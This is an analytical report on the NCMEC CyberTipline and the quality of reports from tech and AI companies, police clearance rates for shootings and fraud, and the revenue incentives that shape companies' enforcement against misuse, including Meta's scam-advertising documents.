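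NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. About 77% involved users outside the United States, and NCMEC could link 1.9 million to a US state. Federal agencies handle some of those 1.9 million, but if the task forces shared them all equally, each would receive about 31,000 a year, or 85 a day. NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent.

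### Two reports that look the same

People in the field already knew that the police had too many reports of online child sexual exploitation. The Stanford Internet Observatory's 2024 study, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, argues that officers also can't tell which reports deserve their time. Its researchers interviewed 66 people at technology companies, police agencies, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and other organisations, and spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. About 58 of the 66 worked mainly on the US, so the findings may not apply elsewhere.

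Its main example is a pair of reports, each about a person who uploaded a single piece of CSAM. Investigating one leads nowhere, while investigating the other uncovers someone who is abusing children. The officer could not have known from the reports which to investigate first. The researchers present this as a typical situation, not as two documented cases. Grossman added that the abuser may usually be very careful and have slipped up only once, so an officer can't conclude from a single report that the offender is a minor one.

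Software cannot rank two identical reports without information from elsewhere. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) suggests that NCMEC check whether an uploader's internet address is also known for sharing CSAM on peer-to-peer networks, where people exchange files directly. A match would give the officer a reason to start with that report.

They also describe how reports of memes and of users who have already been reported can take up a detective's morning. The detective spends half an hour on a horrific video before realising that the uploader, "bobthecat4", is the "bobthecat3" of an earlier report from another company. Closing three more reports, all of a familiar meme that is technically illegal, takes 15 minutes. Companies can tick a box marked "Potential Meme", which lets police set such reports aside, but they often leave it blank.

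NCMEC could link more of these reports automatically, but it has struggled to improve its software. It pays engineers less than technology companies do and often loses staff to them. Legal restrictions also limit its use of cloud computing. Even when NCMEC finds that two reports concern the same person, a police department's software may not display the link.

### When police may not open the file

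In 2016 a federal appeals court held that NCMEC is a government body or agent, so the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches apply to it. In 2021 another appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the reporting company has already viewed it. Other courts have allowed officers to open a file without a warrant when its hash matched known CSAM, even if no one at the company had viewed it. Where local courts have not decided the question, a cautious officer gets a warrant to protect any later prosecution.

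Companies have a good reason to automate their reports, since it spares their staff from viewing the images. But when a report is made with almost no human judgement, an officer may need a warrant from a judge before opening the file. A warrant can take days or weeks, according to The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material on social media*, and automated reports often lack the information an officer needs to obtain one.

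The rule can also cover text. Some companies attach chat logs that none of their staff have read, so police may need a warrant to read them. This could matter a great deal for AI companies, whose evidence is often a conversation.

The 2016 ruling also makes it harder for NCMEC to give companies feedback. If NCMEC told a company what to search for, a court might treat that company as a government agent too and exclude the evidence. NCMEC therefore hesitates to put best practices in writing. The Stanford researchers suggested that another organisation publish a list of the most useful report fields, such as the uploader's internet address, the time of the incident and the location of the victim.

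Congress has fixed one problem with the reporting system. Companies used to have to keep reported material for only 90 days, and it was often gone by the time police asked for more information. The REPORT Act extended this period to a year. NCMEC is also modernising the system's software, but in January 2026 that work was still at an early stage, and NCMEC expected it to take several years.

### What the AI label covers

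NCMEC initially counted 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, compared with 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. NCMEC's *Generative AI* later gave a revised total of just over 400,000, or about 2% of all reports, excluding Amazon's false ones.

Amazon's reports were about data for training its AI models, not about chatbot users. Before training, the company scanned billions of files from the public web and reported 1,098,047 as possible CSAM. After people reviewed these, Amazon found that only 4,376 were CSAM and withdrew the rest. If Amazon scanned two billion files, it wrongly flagged only about one in 1,800, but CSAM was so rare among them that 99.6% of the flags were still false.

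These were hash matches, which usually leave little doubt. But some matching tools accept near matches so that they can find resized or cropped pictures. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, an Amazon spokesperson said the company had intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold". The reliability of a hash match therefore depends on how closely the files must match, which companies rarely publish.

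NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the remaining AI-related reports by what they describe. All the numbers are minimums.

| What the report describes | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A user altered or otherwise used a CSAM file with an AI tool, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| AI played some part, but the report does not make clear how | 133,000 |
| A user uploaded a file and typed prompts to try to generate CSAM | 30,000 |
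| A company found CSAM in AI training data | 12,000 |
| A user generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

These add up to 330,000, about 70,000 short of the revised total. Where the use of AI is clear, nearly nine in ten reports involve a user giving an existing file to an AI tool. Only 7,000 are listed as cases of generating or possessing AI-made CSAM, although some of the other attempts may have succeeded.

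Many people mistook the 2025 increase for a rise in AI-made images, partly because the reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn, one of the Stanford researchers, points out that companies tick it for known images in training data, text requests, uploads and newly generated images. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, for instance, describe more than 440,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as reports of AI-generated material, though most came from Amazon's scanning.

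Companies also fail to label many AI-generated images and videos. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 as AI-generated, while the companies that reported them had labelled just over 11,000. Investigators looking for a real child in danger need this label to be accurate.

### What AI companies report

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI submitted 126,597 reports and Anthropic 15,079. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had already submitted more than 127,000 by 22 April, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to Fernández (2026), who handles its government relations in the Americas. These totals are a poor guide to which company has the most abuse, because they also depend on how many users each company has, what its product can do with images and how hard it looks for abuse.

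Anthropic made 12,614 of its reports, or 84%, after matching files against known CSAM. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images, and 193 concerned other exploitation, such as grooming. Anthropic describes both detection methods as ways to find CSAM that users upload. A known image existed before the user uploaded it to Claude, so a match doesn't necessarily involve anything made with AI.

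Uploads are also easier to detect because they can match known files, while a newly generated image has no match. If the model refuses to make the image, the company can report only the request. OpenAI has said it reports both requests and uploads, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, but its published total does not separate them.

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC averaged about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals it announced for the third quarter of 2026. The law requires only the NCMEC reports, but that cannot explain the whole difference, because a known abuse image is much easier to recognise than a real plan for violence. A duty to report threats would probably produce far fewer reports than the existing duty does, or far less reliable ones.

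### Complaints about Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, submits about half of all CyberTipline reports. In a 2026 trial in New Mexico, a jury heard that the company had submitted an overwhelming number of tips while allowing groomers to reach children on its platform, according to MLex. Fallon McNulty, who heads the CyberTipline, was one of the witnesses.

NCMEC made more specific complaints in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that March. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* lists "consistency and quality issues" in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's 2025 reports on enticement and trafficking. Police could not pursue many of these reports. Other Meta reports were duplicates or contained violent material unrelated to children.

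Meta (2026) disputed this description, saying that it had made more than 100 technical improvements since May 2024 and had fixed the problems with duplicates and unrelated violent material. It attributed the surge in enticement reports partly to the REPORT Act. It has also worked with NCMEC to group copies of viral memes into one report, which helped reduce the total in 2024.

Even a correct flag can be useless to police if the report does not explain it adequately. Meta uses software to estimate whether someone who claims to be an adult is really a child. Officers told the company that its reports did not explain these estimates well enough to persuade a judge to approve a request for records. In 2025 Meta added an explanation, the user's profile text and at least 30 messages of conversation to the relevant reports.

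Meta's letter also describes an approximate test of better sorting. In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC introduced a separate category for sexual messages to a child without aggravating factors, so that NCMEC could keep these lower-priority reports out of the task forces' queues. Four months later, Meta discovered that an error in NCMEC's code was sending them to the task forces anyway. By Meta's account, fixing the error cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching task forces by about 45%. This figure measures workload, though, and Meta does not say whether investigators then found more children or whether any of the diverted reports were important.

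### The same complaints about AI companies

AI companies have sent unusable reports too. NCMEC initially judged more than 90% of xAI's 2025 reports impossible to act on because they contained too little information about the user. None of Amazon's 1.1 million reports identified a suspect or a location. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company had designed its system not to keep information about the content or the user.

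NCMEC also lists companies that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out the information needed to determine where the offence happened in more than half of them. The list includes Character Technologies, which runs an AI character chat service, and Invoke AI, which offers image-generation software. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. Their absence is a good sign but a limited one, because a report can include a location and still give an investigator little reason to act.

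xAI's case shows that such a fault can lie entirely in the reporting. By 10 January 2026 it had sent new reports on 28,255 users with fuller information, and it rebuilt its software to include names, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses where available. It did not need to detect any more misuse to make those earlier reports more useful.

Other companies changed after Grassley opened an inquiry in April 2026. TikTok had told NCMEC that it was busy with other priorities and could not say when it would stop reporting irrelevant material. By August it had greatly reduced those reports, which suggests that the obstacle had been priorities more than technology. Grindr, a dating app, had also committed by then to resubmitting about 54,000 reports with better location data. xAI's resubmission came three months before the inquiry, so Grassley cannot deserve all the credit that the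 Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* gives him for improvements at the eight companies he questioned.

### Staffing, report quality and the law

NCMEC's 2025 report does not give the number of arrests or convictions, in any country, that followed from the reports NCMEC handled. It lists more than 275 identified victims of AI-made CSAM since 2023, but the ratio of victims to reports would mean little, because one victim can appear in many reports and many reports concern no identifiable victim.

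Of the Snapchat reports that police gave feedback on, more than 80% were not actionable, though officers may be more likely to comment on bad reports than on good ones. The Stanford researchers recommended that NCMEC and the task forces work with outside researchers to study how reports relate to arrests and the identification of victims. A good first step would be to follow a random sample of reports to their outcomes.

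If a report leaves out the location, extra detectives can't help, because nobody knows which police force should investigate. More than 10% of company reports in 2025 had this problem, but Amazon's withdrawn reports could account for about half of those. Most reports do reach a particular country or state.

Warrants probably matter less. They delay cases and take up officers' time, but an officer with enough information can usually get one, and a company can often remove the need for one by having someone view the file. The rulings may do more harm by discouraging NCMEC from telling companies how to write better reports.

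Staffing is probably the tightest limit on investigating complete reports. If each report took five minutes to close, as the memes did, a task force would need about 2,600 hours a year to close 31,000 of them, or the time of one or two officers. If each took ten hours to investigate properly, it would need 310,000 hours, or about 170 full-time officers. Even if reports were much better, a task force would have far more leads than it could follow.

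Better reports still look like the best first step, because companies often already have the missing information and can add it without waiting for police to hire anyone. Better reports would also help officers use their limited time on the right cases. Police would then need more investigators to pursue the cases these reports revealed and to check some of the cases that still looked alike.

AI-made images could move the bottleneck back to NCMEC. Alex Stamos, who worked on the Stanford study, said in 2024 that NCMEC had once received a million images in a single day. It took a couple of weeks to recover, and managed that only because nearly all the images were versions of the same meme, which software could group together. Software could not group a million different AI-generated images in this way. NCMEC labelled far fewer files as AI-made, 158,000 over three years, but its staff must still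 work out which of them show a real child who needs help.

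## Why police solve some known crimes and not others

A report of child exploitation may not lead to an arrest because investigators lack time or because evidence is missing, and the two causes are hard to separate. They are easier to separate in shootings, because the police usually know that a crime happened, where, and who the victim was. Catching the shooter then depends on what evidence exists and how hard the police work to find it.

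### How police count a solved crime

The usual measure is the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that police count as solved. US police clear a crime when they arrest and charge at least one person and hand that person over for prosecution. They can also clear it "by exceptional means" if they have identified the offender but the offender has died or the prosecutor refuses the case. About one in ten homicide clearances are exceptional, according to *Unsolved Shootings* (Cook, 2026).

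The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) gives clearance rates only for violent crime and property crime overall. The murder clearance rate below is Asher's estimate from monthly FBI data, in *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* (2026). The two rates for shootings come from Cook's report.

| Offence | Year | Share cleared |
|---|---|---|
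| Murder | 2025 | about 66.5% |
| Fatal shootings | 2024 | 52% |
| All violent crime | 2025 | 47.4% |
| Nonfatal shootings | 2024 | 34% |
| All property crime | 2025 | 17.4% |

These rates leave out crimes that nobody reports, and they don't show what happens in court. In Durham, North Carolina, police made an arrest in 16% of nonfatal shootings, but only 11% led to both an arrest and a prosecution.

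Departments also differ in what they count as a cleared crime. *The Criminal Investigation Process* (Chaiken, Greenwood and Petersilia, 1976) found that departments claimed between 0.38 and 4.04 clearances per arrest. Some cleared a car theft as soon as they recovered the car, even if they never found the thief.

Clearance rates can fall while police work improves. The US homicide clearance rate fell from over 90% in the early 1960s to around 60% in the 1990s, yet the share of homicides that ended in a conviction rose. Cook concludes that police had stopped arresting people on weak evidence. An AI company could likewise raise the share of its flags that end in a ban by requiring less evidence.

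The murder clearance rate has recovered from about 50% in 2021 and 2022. Asher attributes this partly to a fall in the number of murders and in the share committed with guns, since gun murders are harder to solve. The FBI's murder rate fell by 38% between 2022 and 2025, from 6.6 to 4.1 per 100,000 people, but cleared murders (the murder rate multiplied by the clearance rate) fell by only 17%, from about 3.3 to 2.7 per 100,000. Detectives may have had more time for each case because there were fewer new ones, though the remaining murders may also have been easier to solve.

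### Fatal and nonfatal shootings in Boston

*Why Do Gun Murders Have a Higher Clearance Rate Than Gunshot Assaults?* (Cook, Braga and colleagues, 2019) tests whether extra investigation leads to more arrests. It compares fatal and nonfatal shootings, because police work much harder on a shooting if the victim dies. The data cover all 204 fatal shootings in Boston from 2010 to 2014 and a representative sample of 231 nonfatal ones, and come from detectives' files, forensic databases and interviews with investigators.

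Boston police made an arrest in 43% of the fatal cases and 19% of the nonfatal ones. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports when those arrests happened.

| Time of first arrest | Fatal shootings | Nonfatal shootings |
|---|---|---|
| Within two days | 11% | 11% |
| Later | 32% | 8% |
| Total | 43% | 19% |

The whole gap therefore arose after the first two days. Among cases still unsolved at that point, police eventually made an arrest in about 36% of fatal cases and 9% of nonfatal ones.

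Homicide detectives had lighter caseloads and priority at the crime laboratory, while the district detectives who handled nonfatal shootings also investigated robberies, burglaries and other crimes. Fatal and nonfatal shootings were similar crimes, but the evidence was unequal within hours because of how the police responded. In a typical case, according to slides by Cook in *Policing Gun Violence*, homicide teams collected more evidence at the scene, including seven interviews compared with four for nonfatal shootings. After leaving the scene, homicide detectives did a median of two more interviews and obtained a median of one search warrant, while both medians were zero for nonfatal shootings.

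The additional work seems to have produced evidence that helped solve cases. *Improving Police Clearance Rates of Shootings* (Braga, 2021) reports that detectives named a cooperative eyewitness as the key to solving 28% of all homicide cases and 14% of nonfatal shootings. They named ballistics, video, fingerprints or phone records more than 100 times in homicide cases and 24 times in nonfatal shootings.

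Most of the gap in clearance rates between fatal and nonfatal shootings came from gang and drug cases, the hardest to solve. In Cook's slides, whose preliminary totals differ slightly from the published ones, police cleared 40% of fatal gang and drug shootings but 12% of nonfatal ones. For personal disputes, where someone can often name the shooter, the rates were 67% and 56%, though there were only 46 such cases. Police cleared all eight domestic shootings, whether or not the victim died.

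### Is survival a matter of chance?

The comparison is fair only if fatal and nonfatal shootings are about equally hard to solve. *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury* (Braga and Cook, 2018) examined this by comparing 220 people killed with 291 wounded in Boston shootings during the same five years. The two groups were similar in age, sex, race, criminal record and police district, and in the motive for the shooting.

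The odds of death were 4.5 times higher for victims shot with a large-calibre gun than for those shot with a small-calibre one. Yet calibre had no detectable connection with the motive or the number of shots and wounds, so it doesn't seem to have reflected how determined the shooter was to kill. Many of the murders could have been nonfatal shootings if the bullet had been smaller or had landed a few centimetres away.

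However, the fatal and nonfatal shootings differed in ways that could affect an investigation. About 25% of the fatal shootings happened indoors, compared with 13% of the nonfatal ones, and indoor scenes tend to yield more usable physical evidence. Shooters fired an average of 6.1 times in fatal cases and 4.4 times in nonfatal ones, and 65% of the dead had several wounds, compared with 27% of survivors. Someone who keeps firing may be more determined to kill, and may also leave more evidence.

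A surviving victim can also make a case harder to solve. Cook writes that a victim's refusal to cooperate "effectively dooms the investigation", and prosecutors are reluctant to go ahead without the victim's testimony. In a survey of Chicago inmates who had survived shootings, half said they could have given police useful information about the shooter, but most chose not to. Even with equal resources, police might therefore solve nonfatal shootings less often than fatal ones. The identical arrest rates in the first two days suggest that easy cases were equally common in both groups, but they are weak evidence about whether the remaining cases were equally hard.

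Denver's experience helps with this objection because the victims survived both before and after the city changed how it investigated these cases. It created a unit to investigate nonfatal shootings as thoroughly as homicides. According to Braga, the city solved 65% of nonfatal shootings in the first seven months of 2020, up from 39%. The period is short and there is no comparison group, but the increase is larger than the gap in solve rates between fatal and nonfatal cases in Boston.

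Lighter caseloads may not help police solve many more cases. In 2017, Baltimore had 57 homicide detectives for 483 murders, or about eight cases each, and 26 detectives for 703 nonfatal shootings, or 27 each. Yet police cleared 25% of the fatal shootings and roughly 23% of the nonfatal ones. Eight murders a year may still have been too many for each detective, or witnesses may have been unwilling to talk to either group of detectives.

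### The older view of detective work

In the 1970s, Chaiken and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, concluded that detectives contribute little to solving most crimes. They surveyed 153 large police departments, visited more than 25 of them and analysed daily records of detectives' work in Kansas City. Patrol officers made about 30% of clearances by arresting someone at the scene. In roughly another 50%, the suspect's identity was already known, and detectives mainly had to find the suspect and prepare the case for court.

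The remaining 20% or so of clearances might have depended on investigation, but most of these came from patrol officers, tips from the public or routine checks that a clerk could have done. The researchers estimated that special detective techniques accounted for at most 2.7% of all clearances. *The Criminal Investigation Process*, the study's first volume (Greenwood and Petersilia, 1975), concluded that police could eliminate or redirect about half of their investigative effort without unduly reducing its effectiveness.

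The 2.7% is a share of the crimes that police solved under existing practice, so it doesn't show how many others they could have solved with more work. Kansas City detectives worked on only 32% of reported cases and spent less than a day on most of those. If a department rarely investigates burglaries, investigation will explain few of its burglary clearances.

RAND also made an exception for homicide, robbery and commercial theft, where the quality of an investigation could make a substantial difference. Its Kansas City estimate for homicide was 10.2% of clearances, but this was based on so few cases that the true figure could have been as high as 37%. The Boston results therefore contradict RAND less than they seem to. The arrests in the first two days look much like the quick clearances RAND described, while the later arrests in fatal cases show what more persistent work might add.

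RAND also found that arrests per officer rose almost in proportion to the number of serious crimes, up to about 35 crimes per officer a year. Above that level, arrests hardly rose with more crime. About 20% of departments were above it. The pattern is only a correlation, but it suggests a limit on capacity, like that of a review team whose queue grows while the number of cases it finishes stays the same.

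The policing researcher John Eck later divided cases into three groups: those police cannot solve with any reasonable effort, those they can solve with almost no effort, and those they will solve only if they work on them. Good triage would send detectives mainly to the third group. The first two days of a case may help them tell whether it belongs there.

### More detectives in Boston

Boston police tried to improve their homicide investigations in 2012, after years of clearing a smaller share of murders than the country as a whole. They added a third detective to each squad and hired a civilian analyst to search databases. They also added a second officer to support victims' families and witnesses, expanded training, wrote standard procedures and held monthly meetings where detectives criticised one another's open cases.

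*Can Police Improve Homicide Clearance Rates?* (Braga and Dusseault, 2017) compares 314 homicides from the five years before the change with 151 from the three years after it. The clearance rate rose from 47.1% to 56.9%, which is roughly five more cleared cases a year out of about 50 homicides. Detectives interviewed more witnesses after leaving the scene, and the share of cases with DNA testing rose from 29% to 43%.

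The estimated chance of clearing the killing of a 24-year-old Black man shot outdoors in a gang dispute, a particularly hard kind of case, rose from 28% to 43%. This suggests that easier cases alone do not explain the improvement in the police's record.

In the rest of Massachusetts, the clearance rate fell from 60.0% to 45.1% over the same period. Boston therefore gained almost 25 percentage points relative to the rest of the state, but about 15 of those points came from the decline elsewhere, which may have had causes that never affected Boston. Boston's own increase of 9.8 points is barely statistically significant. But the researchers counted clearances up to March 2016, so police had more time to solve the earlier homicides, which may have hidden part of the improvement.

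Braga later gave the rate after the reforms as 66%. The difference seems to come from the definition, since Eng's news report quotes the original study as finding a larger gain when it included cases awaiting a grand jury's decision. The evaluators were also close to the project, as Dusseault worked in the police commissioner's office and Braga had advised the commissioner. They could not tell which reforms mattered most, so the result does not prove that extra detectives alone would have produced the same gain.

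Overall, the later evidence suggests that investigation helps police solve shootings and homicides. RAND's conclusion may still hold for minor thefts, where there is often no witness and a thorough investigation could cost more than the stolen goods are worth.

### Sensors, cameras and unused fingerprints

If police mainly lacked information about crimes, better detection technology should help them solve more. Gunshot sensors test this idea because they detect gunfire with microphones and alert police even if nobody calls. Route Fifty's *What cities should know about ShotSpotter technology* (2024) describes research on one such system in Kansas City and Chicago. In Kansas City, police recovered far more guns and ballistic evidence in the area with sensors than in comparison areas. Gun recoveries also rose in Chicago.

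The Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports that the sensors had no effect on clearance rates for gun violence in either city. They did bring officers to the scene faster, according to the National Institute of Justice. But in Kansas City, police were 15% more likely to classify a sensor alert as "unfounded" than an emergency call. Some of those alerts may have been false, while others may have been real shots that left no trace, since revolvers do not eject their cartridge cases.

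A cartridge case proves that someone fired a gun, but police still have to connect the gun to a person. That may be why faster responses and more evidence did not lead to more clearances. Some of the extra evidence may also have come from gunfire that hit nobody.

Chicago had better results when it improved its use of evidence it could already collect. The city had 35,000 public cameras, but detectives lacked the time, training and equipment to make full use of the recordings. In 2019 the police opened three centres where trained officers obtained and processed video and phone data for detectives. The amount of video evidence had doubled by the end of the first year.

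In Chicago, the share of homicides that led to an arrest and prosecution rose from 18% in 2018 to 25% in 2020, while clearance rates in other cities generally fell. Cook, who led the evaluation, cautions that it cannot prove the centres caused the increase, because conditions in 2020 were so unusual. The city had also assigned more detectives to violent crime. Detectives reported that prosecutors began to expect video with each case, so the centres may also have strengthened cases in ways that don't show up in the number of prosecutions.

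RAND had found a similar problem with fingerprints in the 1970s. Chaiken and colleagues examined about 200 home burglaries in each of three California cities.

| City | Burglaries where police recovered prints | Burglaries where prints identified the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Long Beach | 29.4% | 1.5% |
| Berkeley | 32.2% | 1.1% |
| Richmond | 60.5% | 1.2% |

Richmond recovered fingerprints about twice as often as the other cities but identified no more burglars. Each city identified only two or three, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers attributed the result to departments being able to compare a print easily with a known suspect's but having little capacity to search their files without a suspect. In some departments, technicians who did such searches solved far more cases per year of work than detectives did. More searching would probably have helped more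 than collecting more prints.

An AI company that generates more flags without improving its ability to investigate them could repeat Richmond's experience. Tools that link several accounts to one person are closer to Chicago's video centres, because they help staff use evidence the company already has.

### Fraud and other crimes at a distance

Most chatbot misuse for profit resembles fraud more than a shooting, and the headline clearance rates do not cover fraud. The 17.4% clearance rate for property crime covers burglary, theft and vehicle theft. The FBI separately counted 905,038 fraud offences with 983,088 victims in 2025, but its summary gives no clearance rate for them.

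Older evidence suggests that police solve fraud mainly when they already know who did it. In RAND's Kansas City sample, police had identified the offender from the start in 90% of the forgery and fraud cases they cleared, and special detective work solved none. A scammer who uses a false name and a foreign bank account hides the information those clearances depended on.

British payment fraud shows how few cases the criminal courts can deal with. The banks' specialist police unit secures roughly 50 convictions a year. Even if each one accounted for 1,000 cases, together they would cover less than 2% of the online card fraud cases recorded in 2025. Other police teams also secure convictions, but the total would have to rise enormously to cover most cases.

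### Prosecutions that involve AI

The FBI's summary has no category for crimes committed with AI, so its data don't show how many there were or how many led to charges. Individual cases give some idea of how such prosecutions begin. Company reports started the cases against the Brazilian farmer, the Claude user in Lee County, and the Florida man accused of planning to kill his former girlfriend. The Florida State University shooting case began with the attack rather than a company report.

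That three-in-four proportion means little, because a company has good reason to publicise a referral that led to an arrest, and journalists are likely to notice a chatbot that helped expose a murder plan. But if police charge a fraudster after a victim complains and then find ChatGPT on the suspect's phone, the AI company may play no part and the case may attract no attention.

OpenAI's published count of referrals leaves out arrests and charges, so it does not fill this gap. The FBI's national crime database already records details such as the weapon used and the relationship between victim and offender. If police also recorded whether AI was involved and whether a company's report began the investigation, researchers could compare those cases with others.

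### A known suspect and an uncertain crime

A referral about a violent conversation may give police the user's name, email address and payment details without showing whether a crime has happened or ever will. This limits the comparison with shootings, where police know there was a crime but often don't know who committed it. Police who receive a referral have to look for a weapon, a target or other preparations, and they may find that the user was only writing fiction.

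Clearance rates are a poor measure of how well police prevent attacks. If police visit a troubled user, arrange treatment and remove a gun, they may prevent an attack without arresting anyone. If written threats are a crime, police can instead clear a case almost immediately by arresting someone who never intended to act. A force that wanted a high clearance rate would have reason to prefer the arrest.

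The comparison is closer for hacking and fraud, where there may already be a victim and the main task is to identify the offender. The company is then like an eyewitness who saw part of the crime. Boston detectives got more information from witnesses by going back to them as a case developed, and police may also need to ask a company further questions about payments, linked accounts or the rest of a conversation. The company cannot anticipate all of those questions in a single report sent on the day of a ban.

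Persistence may also matter in cases of possible violence. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI banned the shooter's first account, while Boston police made their easiest arrests within two days. In eight months a user can buy a weapon, recover from a crisis or lose interest in violence, so investigators may have to check on the same person several times. Each check takes time from other cases, and repeated police visits can harm someone who was never dangerous.

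## What companies gain and lose by acting on misuse

When an AI company acts on misuse, it pays reviewers and may lose a customer, while much of the benefit goes to strangers, such as people a scammer would have defrauded. They never learn that a ban protected them, and they pay the company nothing for it. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses may therefore act on less misuse than would be best overall, even if its flags are accurate.

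### Private and social costs

| Action | Cost to the company | Benefit to the company | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a flag | Staff time, privacy complaints | Fewer mistaken bans | Reviewers read private conversations |
| Ban an account | Lost revenue, appeals | Less risk of lawsuits and bad publicity | Victims may avoid harm; innocent users lose their work |
| Refer a user to the police | Expert staff, lost trust, privacy claims | Less blame if an attack follows | Possible victims are safer; police spend time; innocent users may face investigation |
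| Do nothing | Lawsuits, fines and bad publicity if the misuse comes to light | Keeps the revenue | Victims bear most of the harm |

A simple model shows how far the company's interests can differ from society's. Let p be the chance that a flagged customer is misusing the service, and H the harm that a ban would then prevent. The company would eventually bear a share s of that harm through lawsuits, fines or a damaged reputation. It earns m from the customer, guilty or innocent. L is the total loss, to the customer and the company together, from banning someone innocent. Leaving out the cost of review, the company gains from a ban when:

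p > m ÷ (s × H)

Society gains when the expected harm prevented, p × H, exceeds the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − p) × L. That gives:

p > L ÷ (H + L)

Suppose banning a guilty customer prevents $10,000 of harm, while mistakenly banning an innocent one costs that customer $1,550 and the company the revenue it would have earned from them.

| Customer | Share of harm the company bears | Company bans above | Society would ban above |
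|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $950 to the company | 10% | 95% certainty | 20% |
| Worth $950 to the company | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Worth $10 to the company | 10% | 1% | 13% |

In the first row, the company tolerates a great deal of probable misuse because it loses $950 by acting and expects others to bear most of the harm. In the last row, it bans too readily because the user bears most of the harm from a mistake. The same company can therefore be too lenient with valuable customers and too harsh with those who bring in little money. It may also be too harsh when it is the victim, as in distillation. If it bore all the harm, it would ban a $950 customer when it was just 9.5% certain of misuse.

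### Meta's documents on scam advertising

The best-documented case of revenue limiting enforcement is advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters described internal Meta documents in November and December 2025, in articles now collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year.

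Meta's systems had flagged many of the advertisers responsible, but Meta banned an advertiser only if the systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged other likely scammers more to win its ad auctions, which made scams less profitable but also earned Meta more from each scam ad it still ran. Small advertisers could keep their accounts until Meta had flagged them at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, and some of the biggest spenders kept theirs after more than 500 strikes.

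Meta also limited how much revenue enforcement could cost. In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Legitimate ads blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit. If prohibited ads still made up 10.1% of revenue, the limit would have allowed the team to remove about 1.5% of them by value.

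Fines were too small to outweigh Meta's revenue from scam ads. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. Most victims used Meta's products for free, so Meta usually didn't lose a paying customer when someone was scammed.

Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. In tests, charging suspected scammers more had reduced scam reports and slightly lowered revenue.

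The documents partly support Meta's reply. Meta planned to cut the share of revenue from prohibited ads from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That drop of 2.8 percentage points is almost 19 times the 0.15% limit. Unless honest advertisers quickly bought most of the freed ad space, the limit can't have applied to everything Meta did.

Meta's actions in China are harder to explain without incentives. In the second half of 2024, a special team showed that Meta could reduce prohibited ads quickly, cutting them from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese revenue. Meta then asked the team to pause and later disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had ordered staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

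In May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited Chinese ads in a month. Most of the spending came through protected agency partners. When someone asked whether Meta would punish those partners, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the $28 million. Stone said that these figures were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

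Some failures were not about money, though they involved rules, protections and staffing levels that Meta itself had set. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and staff concluded that only 23% broke the letter of its rules. Flagged ads from protected agencies also kept running until a person reviewed them, which could take days or never happen.

### What carries over to AI companies

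AI companies gain less from some kinds of misuse than advertising platforms do. A scammer pays Meta more to reach more people, but a chatbot subscriber pays a fixed fee. If a scam centre uses a $20 subscription so heavily that it costs $50 a month to serve, banning the account saves the company $30 a month. Fake accounts on free trials bring in no revenue.

An AI company that charges by usage is in a position closer to Meta's, because a customer who sends more requests pays more, whatever their purpose. A company might also hesitate to cut off a business that spends millions, especially if only a few of that business's users are responsible for the misuse. However, no documents like Meta's seem to have emerged showing that an AI company limits how much revenue it will lose to enforcement or demands more certainty before banning large customers.

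The problem of outside victims applies fully to AI companies and may be worse for them. Someone who loses money to a scam on Facebook may stop using Facebook, but someone who receives a fraudulent message written with a chatbot may have no chatbot subscription to cancel.

Meta and Anthropic have both acknowledged that enforcement can reduce revenue. Meta has told US securities regulators in its disclosures that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue". According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has similarly warned that enforcement against misuse may slow its revenue growth. These warnings don't prove that either company held back, and Anthropic expanded its enforcement anyway.

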